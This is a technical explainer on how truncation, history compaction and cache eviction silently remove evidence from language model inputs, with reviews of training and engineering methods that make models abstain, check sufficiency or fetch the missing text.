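A user can easily notice a loop, unlike a confident but wrong answer such as "30 days". But in these tests the cache mostly held the model's own reasoning about a mathematics problem, not a long document, so the results don't show that a model will loop when it loses a contract clause. Both models tested also looped fairly often when nothing was evicted from the cache.

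The effects of eviction also depend on how the software implements it. Kolawole and Smith found that H2O looped on every problem at the smallest budget if the software renumbered the surviving tokens to close the gaps, but did reasonably well if each token kept its original position. Very poor results under eviction, such as the single correct answer out of 69 in Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's test, could therefore be partly due to how the software handles the cache.

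## Can a model be trained to refuse when compression has removed its evidence?

In the earlier example about the film *UHF*, compression removed the name of the distributor's founder, Mike Medavoy, and the model that Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari tested answered "Kevin Smith". After training, the same model replied that it could not determine the answer from the available context.

If the name survives compression, the model should still answer "Mike Medavoy". Teaching it to answer in that case and refuse when the evidence is gone requires examples of both. The researchers made them by running the compressor KVzip on each text, deleting the tokens it would evict and giving the model the rest as an ordinary prompt. Their main results are therefore about text cut from the input, and they tested a compressed cache separately.

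### Deciding when the model should refuse

Each question has one or more evidence spans, the short stretches of text that the answer depends on. The survival fraction of a span *S* is

*ρ*(*S*) = tokens of *S* that survive / all tokens of *S*

The label follows from the survival fractions:

- If every span keeps at least 0.8 of its tokens, the model should answer.
- If any span keeps less than 0.3, it should refuse.
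- Otherwise, the researchers discard the example.

Suppose the founder's name is three tokens long, the median length of a span in the study, and the distributor's name is intact.

| Tokens of the name kept | Survival fraction | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.00 | Answer |
| 2 | 0.67 | Discard |
| 1 | 0.33 | Discard |
| 0 | 0.00 | Refuse |

An example with a three-token name counts only if compression keeps all three tokens or removes all three. This keeps the labels clear, but the study doesn't test what a model does with part of a name. Partial names are common at moderate compression. The test set has 100 usable examples with 5% of the text kept, but only 48 with 50% kept.

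The same rule fails if the span is a whole paragraph. When the compressor keeps half the text, it keeps roughly half of each paragraph, so the survival fraction is near 0.5 and the rule discards the example. In a trial with 50 questions, it discarded all 50. Paragraph labels could also be wrong. If a supporting paragraph of about 100 tokens loses only the three tokens of the founder's name, its survival fraction is about 0.97, and the model would be trained to answer.

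Short spans were easy to find because the questions come from Musique, which breaks each question into steps, each with a short answer. Software only had to locate those answers in the text. A company's contracts don't come with such annotations, so someone would have to create them.

### Training and the main result

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari used about 2,600 training examples made from two-step questions (find the distributor of *UHF*, then the distributor's founder), with between 5% and 80% of the text kept. They left the parameters of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of 10.1 million additional parameters (0.13% as many as the model has).

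Training minimises a sum of two terms:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(right answer | shortened text, question) − Σ log *P*(refusal | shortened text, question)

The first sum covers the examples labelled "answer", and the second covers those labelled "refuse". Both are needed because the first sum alone would not discourage the model from answering without evidence, and the model could do perfectly on the second alone by refusing everything.

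The refusal is a fixed sentence about the available context, which is safer than a statement about the world. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with questions about features added to *Minecraft* after the models' search material was written. Given related search results, the models wrongly claimed in 14% of replies that the feature didn't exist.

The researchers tested the trained model on 463 examples from other questions. In 366 of them, compression had removed the evidence. The unaided model gave confident wrong answers to 232 of these (63%), and the trained model to 7 (2%). In the 97 examples with the evidence intact, right answers rose from 47 to 54, so the trained model wasn't refusing everything. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure reduced confident wrong answers from 228 to 10.

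### A rule that never reads the text

The study's main score is honest accuracy, the share of examples in which the model either answers correctly when the evidence is present or refuses when it is missing. Training raised it from 0.32 to 0.86, but a rule based only on the retention ratio scores 0.93.

This is possible because the share of text kept almost determines whether the correct label is to answer or refuse. Only 6 of 342 examples kept their evidence when 30% of the text or less remained, compared with 69 of 73 when 80% remained. Answering at 80% and refusing at every lower ratio would be correct for 431 of 463 examples (93%), made up of 362 refusals and 69 answers.

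The comparison slightly favors the rule, because its 0.93 counts every decision to answer as a correct answer. The unaided model answered only 36 of the 69 answerable questions correctly at 80% retention. If the rule had to rely on those answers, it would score 398 of 463, or 0.86, the same as the trained model. Even so, the overall score can't show that the trained model uses the evidence. Nobody told it the ratio, but it could have estimated the ratio from how short or broken the text was.

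Results at a single ratio are more informative, because the model then can't use the ratio to decide which examples to refuse. The table shows honest accuracy at the two most useful ratios. The refusal prompt is an instruction to the unaided model to say that it can't determine the answer if the context lacks enough evidence.

| | 50% kept | 80% kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with evidence intact | 22 of 48 | 69 of 73 |
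| Unaided model | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Unaided model with refusal prompt | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Trained on one compressor | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Trained on three compressors | 0.69 | 0.66 |

At 50%, a rule based on the ratio has to treat all 48 examples alike, so it gets at most 26 right, or 0.54. The trained models do better than this, and the one trained on three compressors is clearly better than the unaided model. But its lead over the refusal prompt could be due to chance, even when the results for four compressors are combined (*p* = 0.17).

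At 80%, the prompt made the model abstain too often, on 49% of the answerable questions, compared with 10% for the model trained on three compressors. The prompt did about as badly with every compressor, so the result looks solid, but the researchers tried only this one short instruction. They leave open whether asking the model to reason first or to check its answer would work better.

The slice at 80% is a weak test of whether a model refuses when the evidence is gone. Only 4 of its 73 examples call for a refusal, so a model that always answered would still score well.

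### Same length, different evidence

A model that refuses whenever its input is short would pass many of these tests, so Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari compared inputs of equal length. For each of the 22 answerable examples at 50%, they tested the half of the tokens that KVzip ranked highest and the half it ranked lowest. The model trained on three compressors answered 14 questions correctly with the top half and refused all 22 with the bottom half.

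The researchers treat this as their decisive test, and it does rule out length as the only cue. But the bottom half consists of the tokens that KVzip ranks as least useful, so it probably also reads much worse, and the model could have been reacting to that.

Another of their tests is closer to silent removal. They took all 97 answerable examples, deleted only the evidence and restored the same number of randomly chosen tokens from elsewhere, leaving almost all of the text unchanged. The refusal rate rose from 16.5% to 56.7%, a good indication that the model responds to what is missing. But it still answered 42 of the 97 questions. A few may have remained answerable because the text gave the same fact twice. Even allowing for that, the model is far worse at detecting this kind of loss than the drop from 232 wrong answers to 7 suggests.

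### Failures when most of the text survives

The trained model has the most trouble when compression removes little text but that text includes the evidence. At 80% retention, the version trained on one compressor answered all four questions it should have refused, while the unaided model answered three. Four examples are very few, but the failures don't look random. Training from three random starting points produced seven confident wrong answers each time, four of them on the same examples in all three runs.

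A test with longer texts shows the same weakness. Without training the model further, the researchers tested it on texts of up to 16,000 tokens that contained hidden facts to look up. When compression had removed the fact, the model refused in 67% to 76% of cases if 20% of the text or less remained, in 11% if 50% remained, and in none if 80% remained.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari conclude that the model learned an easy version of the task, in which heavy deletion is a strong cue to refuse. It hasn't fully learned to check whether the evidence for a question survived. Deleting only page 41 of the supply contract leaves 98% of the text, so the model wouldn't have that cue.

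Some of these failures may come from the training labels. The researchers used GPT-5 to check whether 400 of the shortened texts, 200 with each label, still supported the answer.

| Label | GPT-5: supported | GPT-5: partly | GPT-5: not supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | 123 | 22 | 55 |
| Refuse | 14 | 26 | 160 |

Leaving out the partial cases, the label and the judge agreed on 283 of 352 examples, or 80.4%. They would agree on 49.9% by chance, given how often each chose "supported". Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that is possible:

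*κ* = (0.804 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.61

This is moderate agreement, but the errors in the "answer" labels are more worrying. GPT-5 rejected 55 of these 200 labels, so more than a quarter of the examples may have trained the model to answer without enough support. The usual cause was a missing link between the two steps. For instance, the compressed text might keep the names of the distributor and the founder but lose the statement that the company distributed *UHF*. A rule that checks only the names can't detect this. GPT-5 can be wrong too, but the researchers found the same pattern when they read a sample of the disagreements.

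### Does the training carry over to other compressors?

Compressors score tokens differently, so they delete different ones. The researchers first trained the model only on KVzip's deletions, then on a mixture of deletions by KVzip, Expected Attention and SnapKV. The table shows how much each version improved on the unaided model's honest accuracy.

| Compressor in the test | Trained on KVzip only | Trained on three compressors |
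| --- | --- | --- |
| KVzip | +0.53 | +0.55 |
| Expected Attention | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| SnapKV | +0.21 | +0.53 |
| SnapKV, with the question in view | +0.20 | +0.43 |

Training on KVzip alone carried over well to Expected Attention but poorly to SnapKV. At 50% retention, KVzip shares 75% of its kept tokens with Expected Attention and 62% with SnapKV, so the model seems to have partly learned to recognize the pattern of tokens that KVzip removes. Answering carried over better than refusing. If another compressor happened to keep the evidence, the model could usually use it, but it often failed to detect missing evidence when the pattern of removal was unfamiliar.

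Training on a mix of compressors mostly solved this problem. Of 89 examples that the first version had refused under KVzip but answered wrongly under SnapKV, the second version correctly refused 82. A model trained on random token deletions also did surprisingly well. It scored 0.87 on KVzip's deletions, about the same as the model trained on the mix, and beat the KVzip-only version by 28 points on SnapKV's. The training examples therefore don't need to imitate a particular compressor, at least when the deletions are made in the prompt.

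All of these methods leave gaps scattered through the text. A length limit that drops pages 16 to 45 of the contract leaves 30 pages that read normally. The study doesn't test this kind of cut, and its SnapKV results are a reason not to assume the training would work there too.

### A physically compressed cache

Using surviving evidence is much harder when the system evicts entries from the cache after the model has read the full text. At 80% retention, the unaided model answered 1 of the 69 answerable questions correctly. The model trained on three compressors, with eviction also applied during training, answered 22 correctly, answered 21 wrongly and refused 26.

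This is a large improvement on 1, but the trained model still failed on two-thirds of the questions whose evidence had survived. When the same tokens were deleted from the prompt instead, the prompt-trained version answered 45 of the 69 correctly.

Training on prompts alone gave most of the benefit. The version trained without compressed caches answered 20 of the 69 questions correctly, almost as many as the 22 answered by the version trained with eviction. Training with eviction mainly helped at lower ratios and raised overall honest accuracy from 0.73 to 0.82. Here too, the overall figure overstates the model's ability, since refusing every question would score 0.79. At 50% retention the model scored 0.50, slightly less than the 0.54 for always refusing.

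The choice of training examples also mattered more with a real cache. A model trained with eviction by KVzip alone gave wrong answers to 42 of the 69 questions, twice as many as the model trained on three compressors. Some of its replies were fragments of words. The researchers tested only KVzip's eviction with a real cache, so we don't know how these models would do with another compressor's cache.

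### Removing whole passages instead of tokens

Other researchers remove whole passages from search results to train models to refuse. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of the input for each question: the supporting documents alone, the same documents with distractors, and the distractors alone. The model learns to answer from the first two and to refuse when given the third. Because the same distractors appear with and without the evidence, their presence alone is no reason to refuse.

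Li and colleagues compared this with training on only the first two versions. Both models answered 66% of the supported questions correctly. With the evidence removed, the model trained only to answer still answered every question, while the other refused them all. The results were almost identical for Qwen, Llama and Mistral models.

If training never includes an input without evidence, a model that guesses on such inputs gets the same training score as one that refuses them. The researchers also trained a model only on refusals, and it refused everything. This supports the compression study's use of both terms, which Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari had not tested separately.

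The text that replaces the evidence also matters. When Li and colleagues took the distractors in their refusal examples from other questions, the model still answered 67% of the unsupported questions. It had learned to refuse when the text was unrelated, which is an easier task. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) supports this, reporting 95% correct refusals when random passages replaced the relevant part of a legal text.

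In an earlier, cruder experiment, Joren and colleagues changed the answers of 400 out of 2,000 training examples to "I don't know", choosing the examples either at random or from those with insufficient text. Both versions made Mistral 3 7B abstain more than training on answers alone did. But random relabelling doesn't train the model to associate refusing with missing evidence.

Li and colleagues' perfect result also has a narrow scope. When they removed all but one supporting document, the model still answered 83% of the questions. It had evidently learned to recognise search results with no supporting document, not to check whether it had every fact it needed. A contract missing page 41 resembles this harder case, because the remaining pages are genuine and on topic.

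### Training on partial evidence

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, include that harder case in training. They build four inputs for each of 2,400 questions:

1. The text is unrelated or only weakly related to the question.
2. The text is on topic but lacks a fact needed to reach the answer.
3. The text contains just enough evidence.
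4. The text contains enough evidence and some extra material.

The model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, should refuse on the first two inputs and answer on the last two. It is trained on the right replies as usual, with an extra loss term that pushes its preference to switch from refusing to answering between the second and third inputs. In the test, the preference switched at exactly that point for 81% of the questions.

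The trained model refused 93% of the first two kinds of input combined. Even if all its mistakes were on inputs with partial evidence, it answered at most 13% of those, compared with 83% for the model of Li and colleagues. The models and tests differ, so the training may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that training needs to include examples with only part of the evidence missing.

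On separate unanswerable questions, the model gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a model trained only to answer, but it also refused 23.4% of ordinary answerable questions. A simpler method that used the same four inputs had almost the same error rates, 10.1% and 23.6%. With only one training run, the difference between the two methods could easily be noise, so most of the benefit seems to come from the examples rather than the extra training term.

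### Rewarding the decision to refuse

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training favours those with higher rewards. They replace the supporting passages with distractors in half of the examples, keeping the number of passages the same so the model can't use it as a clue.

The model gets 0.5 points for the right format and another point for correctly classifying the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If it correctly labels the evidence sufficient, it can earn further points for quoting the evidence and giving the right answer. If it labels the evidence insufficient, it may still answer from memory with a warning, but that answer earns no points.

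These rewards slightly favour answering. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence is sufficient and *c* the expected bonus for a good answer. The expected reward is 0.5 + *p*(1 + *c*) for answering and 0.5 + (1 − *p*) for refusing, so answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above 1/(2 + *c*). With a bonus of 1 point, the model should answer if it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the evidence is sufficient.

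On questions about scientific papers, the training raised Qwen3-4B's correct refusals from 42% to 75% but lowered its correct answers from 79% to 74%. On HotpotQA's two-step questions, both rates rose slightly. Training can also make a model better overall but less likely to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 27% to 89%, while its correct refusals fell from 89% to 45%.

Some training makes models refuse too often. Zhao and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter model from Trust-Align, an earlier project that trained models on pairs of better and worse responses. The model refused 98% of the unanswerable questions about scientific papers but answered fewer than 10% of the answerable ones correctly.

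The table compares the main designs. "Before" refers to the untrained model in the first and last rows, and to a model trained only to answer in the other two.

| Study | What the training removes | Answered without evidence, before and after | Correct with evidence, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari | Scattered tokens | 63% → 2% (wrong answers only) | 48% → 56% |
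| Li and colleagues | All supporting documents | 100% → 0% | 66% → 66% |
| Sato and colleagues | All or part of the evidence | 78% → 10% | 55% → 46% |
| Zhao and colleagues, scientific papers, Qwen3-4B | Supporting passages, replaced with distractors | 58% → 25% | 79% → 74% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in their questions, models and scoring. The lowest rates of unsupported answers come from tests where the evidence was missing in much the same way as in training. All four studies used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none removed a block of pages from a long document.

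A developer can add such examples before the final stages of training. *OCC-RAG* (2026) includes questions with insufficient evidence in a large set of artificial training data, with "Not enough information" as the right reply. But later training can weaken a model's ability to refuse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested an open model, Tülu 3, after successive training stages and found that it became worse at abstaining after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions with checkable results. A developer who trains a model to refuse would therefore need to repeat the test after every later stage.

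## What can the people who build the system do about it?

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they control the software around it. That software can refuse to cut a text, cut it more carefully, or tell the model about the cut. It can also instruct the model to abstain, check for the evidence before showing an answer, or let the model fetch the missing text.

### Count first, and refuse to cut

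A program can count the tokens in a request before sending it and return an error if there are too many. Suppose the company uploads its five supply contracts, 200,000 tokens in total, to a product that accepts 110,000. After an error, an employee could ask about two contracts at a time. No text gets lost, but somebody has to deal with the error, and a program that runs overnight may stop.

A limit at the model's interface can't detect that an upload tool or harness removed text earlier, because the shortened request fits. To catch those cuts, the program has to count the tokens in the original document and compare the total with the input count that the provider reports. If the contract has 40,000 tokens and the provider reports an input of 20,500, about half of the contract is missing. The program should count with the model's own tokenizer, because a rough estimate could easily be off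 by more than the length of page 41, which is about 670 tokens.

Refusing to cut is less practical in a session that grows for hours, so Semenov and Dorofeev keep it as a last resort in *Beyond Compaction* (2026). Their software removes old material when an agent's history exceeds a budget, but it never removes anything the user wrote. If nothing else is left to remove, it is designed to report that it can't meet the budget.

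### Cut whole records

When a cut is unavoidable, the software can at least cut between records to avoid leaving broken fragments, as the repaired harness for Linux traces did. It still has to choose which records to drop.

Semenov and Dorofeev base that choice on what the agent used the material for. The agent calls a marking tool at the start and end of each stretch of work to label that stretch as exploration or action. For each action, the agent also lists the explorations that the action relied on. Once the history exceeds 80,000 tokens, a fixed rule removes the oldest finished actions first, because their results, such as edited files, still exist on disk. An exploration becomes removable only after every action that relied on it has been removed. Within an exploration, the rule first removes the agent's reasoning, then search results and directory listings, then file contents and command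 output, until only a short description written by the agent is left.

With this method, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark in a single session of over 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other benchmarks, the two set-ups differed by at most 3 points. But these tasks don't depend on each other, so the agent needed nothing from earlier tasks to do the next one. The result shows that the removals didn't disrupt the work, but it doesn't show whether they would spare facts the agent needs later.

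A small case study on the Linux kernel is more relevant, because its second task built on code from the first. The agent that used ordinary compaction had lost details of that code and had to explore it again, while the agent that used structured removal still had the details. Each agent was run only once.

As with OpenAI's compaction service, a contract the user pasted into a message stays intact, but one the agent opened with a file-reading tool may not. The notice period then remains only if the agent included it in its description, which the agent probably wrote before anyone asked about notice.

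A budget of about 50,000 tokens instead of more than 120,000 made inference up to three times cheaper, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-explored files it had already read.

### Announce the cut

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context editing*, developers can have the service clear the oldest tool results once a conversation passes a set length. The service replaces each result with placeholder text so Claude can see that it was removed. Developers can exempt particular tools, so they could protect the tool that reads contracts. Their own software also keeps the full conversation, but the model can't look anything up there unless they give it a tool for that.

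Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, use a more informative notice. Their harness saves the complete output of every command as a file. If the output is too long to show, the model receives

beginning of the output + notice + end of the output

The notice gives the output's full size and the location of the saved file. The middle of the output is still cut, but the agent knows how much is missing and can search the file for it. The researchers' controlled comparisons varied the agent's tools but not the notice, so we can't tell how much the notice contributed to their results.

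In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) examined what agents do after such a notice. They used 600 published records of coding agents at work, containing 56,164 tool results. The software had cut 518 of these. In 468 cases, the notice included advice on how to recover the missing text, such as narrowing the search. In the other 50, it only marked the cut.

After a notice with advice, agents narrowed the query in 76.9% of their next actions, compared with 44.0% after a bare notice. The second figure is based on only 50 notices and has a margin of error of about 14 points, but the gap is probably too large to be chance. Only one agent stopped working after a notice with advice, and none repeated the command unchanged.

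This is good evidence that agents read such notices and act on them, but it doesn't show that their final answers improved. Kumar and Pandey point out that the records don't show whether the agents recovered the missing content correctly. Nobody assigned the two kinds of notice at random, so the commands or the software may also have differed between the two groups. The collection also excludes runs that hit their step limit, and these might well include runs in which an agent kept searching a shortened log without success.

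A model that receives one shortened contract and has no tools can't make a narrower request, so a notice that text was cut could only help by prompting the model to abstain or warn the user. Placeholders did help models in AbsenceBench find deleted lines, but those models also had the original text for comparison.

Notices also work less well when fragments of the original text remain around them. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, gave two coding agents 100 tasks each and deleted parts of their tool results before the agents could read them. One agent solved 73 tasks when the software replaced about half of the results with a one-line notice. It solved only 29 when the software deleted half of the tokens in every result and added a note. In 67 of those runs, the agent repeated the same command at least ten times in a row.

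The researchers noticed that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. They suggest this as an explanation for the difference, but another possible reason is that replacing half of the results leaves the other half intact, while deleting tokens from every result damages all of them. When the software replaced every tool result with a notice, the agent solved no tasks, since a notice doesn't restore any evidence.

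### What clearing text costs

A placeholder is short, but inserting it into an old part of the conversation can be expensive. Providers charge less for the beginning of a request if it repeats the previous request word for word, because they can reuse the stored key-value cache. Any change to the old text removes the discount for everything from the change onward.

Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, and repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Sending the conversation again costs as much as 10,000 new tokens. If the software clears 5,000 tokens near the start, the next request is charged full price for the remaining 95,000, which is 85,000 more than before. Each later request saves only 500, so it takes 170 of them to recover the extra cost. If the software clears 50,000 tokens at once, the next request costs 40,000 more and each later one saves 5,000, so it takes only 8.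 This is why Anthropic lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found the same problem. When they delayed each deletion by two turns, estimated costs fell in 26 of 42 tests if every input token had the same price, but in none if repeated tokens were cheaper.

Semenov and Dorofeev, by contrast, report savings of 20% to 70% compared with sessions that had no budget. They attribute the savings to a stable beginning that the provider can reuse, but this is hard to reconcile with removing the oldest text. The savings may instead come from sending much shorter requests in very long sessions.

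### Tell the model to abstain

An instruction to abstain is easy to add, but it can suppress correct answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured this effect by inserting invented facts into the novels of Honoré de Balzac. They gave four models texts of up to 1 million tokens, each with 30 questions. Some answers appeared in the text, some had to be inferred, and some weren't there.

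The ordinary prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supports. The stricter prompt also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows scores in percent for the ordinary prompt and then the stricter one.

| Model | Stated facts, correct | Inferred facts, correct | Absent facts, nothing invented |
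| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, longest texts | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

The researchers call the lost answers a "safety tax", but only ChatGPT-5-mini lost many. The added instruction barely affected Gemini and Claude, and DeepSeek invented fewer answers while losing almost no correct ones. Developers therefore have to test the instruction on the model they use.

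For ChatGPT-5-mini, the benefit depends on how often the evidence is missing. With the longest texts, the instruction prevented invented answers to 17% of the questions about absent facts, but lost correct answers to about 18.5% of the others. Let *q* be the share of questions whose evidence is missing, and suppose that an invented answer is exactly as bad as a lost correct one. The instruction then helps if

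17*q* > 18.5(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above 52%. Averaged over all text lengths, the threshold is only about 24%. It would be lower still for a company that could end a contract on the wrong date, because a wrong answer would do more harm than a refusal.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also warn that the last column can mislead, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. They tested only one strict wording and suspect that a softer one would lose fewer correct answers but allow more invented ones. In the compression study, a refusal prompt also made the model refuse far more answerable questions than the trained adapter did.

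### Check the evidence before answering

A separate check can decide whether to show the model's answer, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse. The simplest rule would be to withhold every answer when the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues consider this too blunt, because the strongest models they tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Their alternative, selective generation, also takes the model's confidence into account:

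1. The model answers and estimates the probability that its answer is right. For closed models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with their probabilities, and the software keeps the likelier one.
2. A smaller model checks whether the text is sufficient. It reads the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and one sufficient chunk is enough.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to questions with known answers, combines the two signals into one score.
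4. The software shows the answer if the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains.

As an invented example, let *c* be the model's confidence, and let *s* be 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the fitted formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), with *z* = −2 + 3*c* + 1.5*s*

The developer sets the threshold at 0.7. The table shows how the software would treat three answers.

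| Answer | Confidence | Text sufficient? | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "90 days", from the full contract | 0.80 | Yes | 0.87 | Shown |
| "30 days", from the cut contract | 0.80 | No | 0.60 | Withheld |
| The country of the supplier's home city, from memory | 0.98 | No | 0.72 | Shown |

Confidence alone can't separate the first two answers, while the simple rule would have withheld the third.

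The threshold determines how many questions the system answers, known as its coverage. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes 250 of the 300 wrong answers but also 250 of the 700 right ones. To measure what the sufficiency check adds, we have to compare systems with the same coverage. If confidence alone gave 600 right answers out of 800, its accuracy would be 75%, and the check would have added 5 percentage points.

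In the real tests, the gain was between 2 and 10 points among answered questions. It was above 10 points for Google's Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when the model answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and above 5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted formula gave the check no weight. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy on Musique (18.4%). The check may also have been less useful because it read each chunk separately, and the facts that a Musique question combines can be in different chunks.

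The check needs no record of what the software removed, because it only has to establish that the 30 pages the model received don't give a notice period. It does require a set of questions with known answers for fitting the formula, plus extra calls to a model. The 20,000 remaining tokens of the contract would take 13 chunks.

Joren and colleagues count a right answer as a success even when the input doesn't support it, so the blunt rule may still be better for questions about the terms of a private contract.

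### Let the model fetch what was cut

The remedies described so far can all leave the user without an answer. If the system keeps the original text and gives the model a way to search it, the model may still find page 41. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* with an agent that compacts its history into summaries. The software also saves every message and tool result in a plain text file, which the agent can search for words or patterns after the first compaction.

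The researchers tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a window of 32,768 tokens. It read streams of records between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens long and received the questions only afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after they trained the model to use each method.

| Method | Exact values | Log entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries only | 10.9 → 13.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
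| Placeholders for old tool results | 13.3 → 20.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 |
| Summaries and a searchable file | 93.9 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 95.3 |

The file made a large difference even without training. The second row shows that placeholders help very little with questions like these if the model can't recover the text behind them.

Search helped much less when the answer was something a summary would normally keep. On questions about recorded agent sessions, many of which concern causes and changes, the trained model with the file scored only 0.9 points higher than the one with summaries alone, but used 2.3 times as many tokens.

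On a third task, where the agent had to research three questions at once, the file improved the trained model's accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9%. But training had lowered accuracy without the file from 45.2% to 38.1%. Before training, the model was less accurate with the file (40.9%) than without it, so a developer who can't retrain the model shouldn't count on a gain there.

To search by word, the model also has to know which words to look for, and a contract may not use the phrase "notice period". The system in *Context as an Environment* (2026) therefore leaves an index of short headlines in the model's input. Each headline points to a removed stretch of the history, which the system keeps word for word. With a headline such as "Read clauses 10 to 30 of the contract", the model could find the right place even if it doesn't know how the clause is worded.

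Retrieving the cut text uses some of the tokens that cutting it saved. In the compression system studied in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), each recall resends one original segment, which the system removes after one turn. A complete log may also hold confidential material, so the company has to control who can read it.

### Do models use these tools?

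A search tool helps only if the model calls it. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave a coding agent instructions for using a store that held four notes relevant to its task. The agent never called the store in 114 turns. This was a single run, and the agent may not have needed the notes, since it completed the task without them.

Larger studies show that how often models return to earlier material varies widely. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 consulted its earlier records 0.14 times per task on average, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. In *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026), search agents with ordinary tools returned to only about 3% to 10% of the documents they had left. When the software kept the documents in a workspace that the agents could search, the share rose to 67% to 76% on one benchmark, but only to 12% to 20% on the other.

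Agents seem to look for missing text more often when their input shows that it is missing. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues replaced file contents with a notice, the agents later read 16% to 50% of the deleted contents again, compared with 6% to 14% of the contents left in place. These percentages don't show how often an agent failed to fetch something it needed.

Saha has the harness insert stored notes automatically, for example when the agent opens a particular file. In a separate test, an agent read ten facts once and then went through 108 compactions, and 106 of the summaries contained none of the facts. When the harness inserted the facts again after each compaction, they arrived all 138 times. This works for facts somebody has already chosen to store, but perhaps nobody knew in advance that page 41 would matter.

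### Why a placeholder doesn't carry over to the cache

If the software replaces page 41 of a contract with the line "page 41 omitted", the model reads that line like any other text. Cache eviction happens after the model has read the contract, so the system can't simply put such a line where page 41 was.

The main obstacle is that the model computed the entries for pages 42 to 60 while page 41 was still in the text. To make them consistent with a placeholder, the model would have to process those 19 pages (about 12,700 tokens) again. This would give the same result as cutting the text and announcing the cut, and would lose most of the computation saved by keeping the cache.

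Evicted entries also rarely form a page-shaped gap, because many rules choose them separately for each attention head.

A developer could instead add a general warning at the end of the input, which leaves the earlier entries unchanged. But a warning that some of the contract is no longer available would also apply to questions whose evidence survived, so the model might needlessly decline to answer many of them. To give a more specific warning, the system would have to work out which passages had become unusable.

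Fetching is more promising here, because when a tool returns the text of page 41, the model processes it again and creates new entries. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) provides some indirect support. Its models receive a text compressed into vectors, and they found details substantially better with a tool that returns the original text of a chosen segment. The model still has to detect that it needs the page.

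The table shows which kinds of loss each remedy can address.

| Remedy | Text cut at a length limit | History compacted | Passage never retrieved | Cache entries evicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count tokens and refuse | Yes, if it counts the original | Yes, but the session stops | No | No, the text itself is complete |
| Cut whole records | Partly, the cut may still remove the evidence | Can replace compaction | No | No |
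| Announce the cut | Yes, if the notice reaches the model | Partly, it can't list every lost detail | No, the system doesn't know what it missed | Only as a general warning |
| Tell the model to abstain | Partly, depends on the model | Partly, depends on the model | Partly, depends on the model | Uncertain |
| Check sufficiency | Yes | Yes, if the check reads the summary | Yes | No, if the check reads the full text |
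| Let the model fetch the text | Yes, if the original is stored | Yes, if the original is stored | Yes, by searching again | Probably, by reading the text again |
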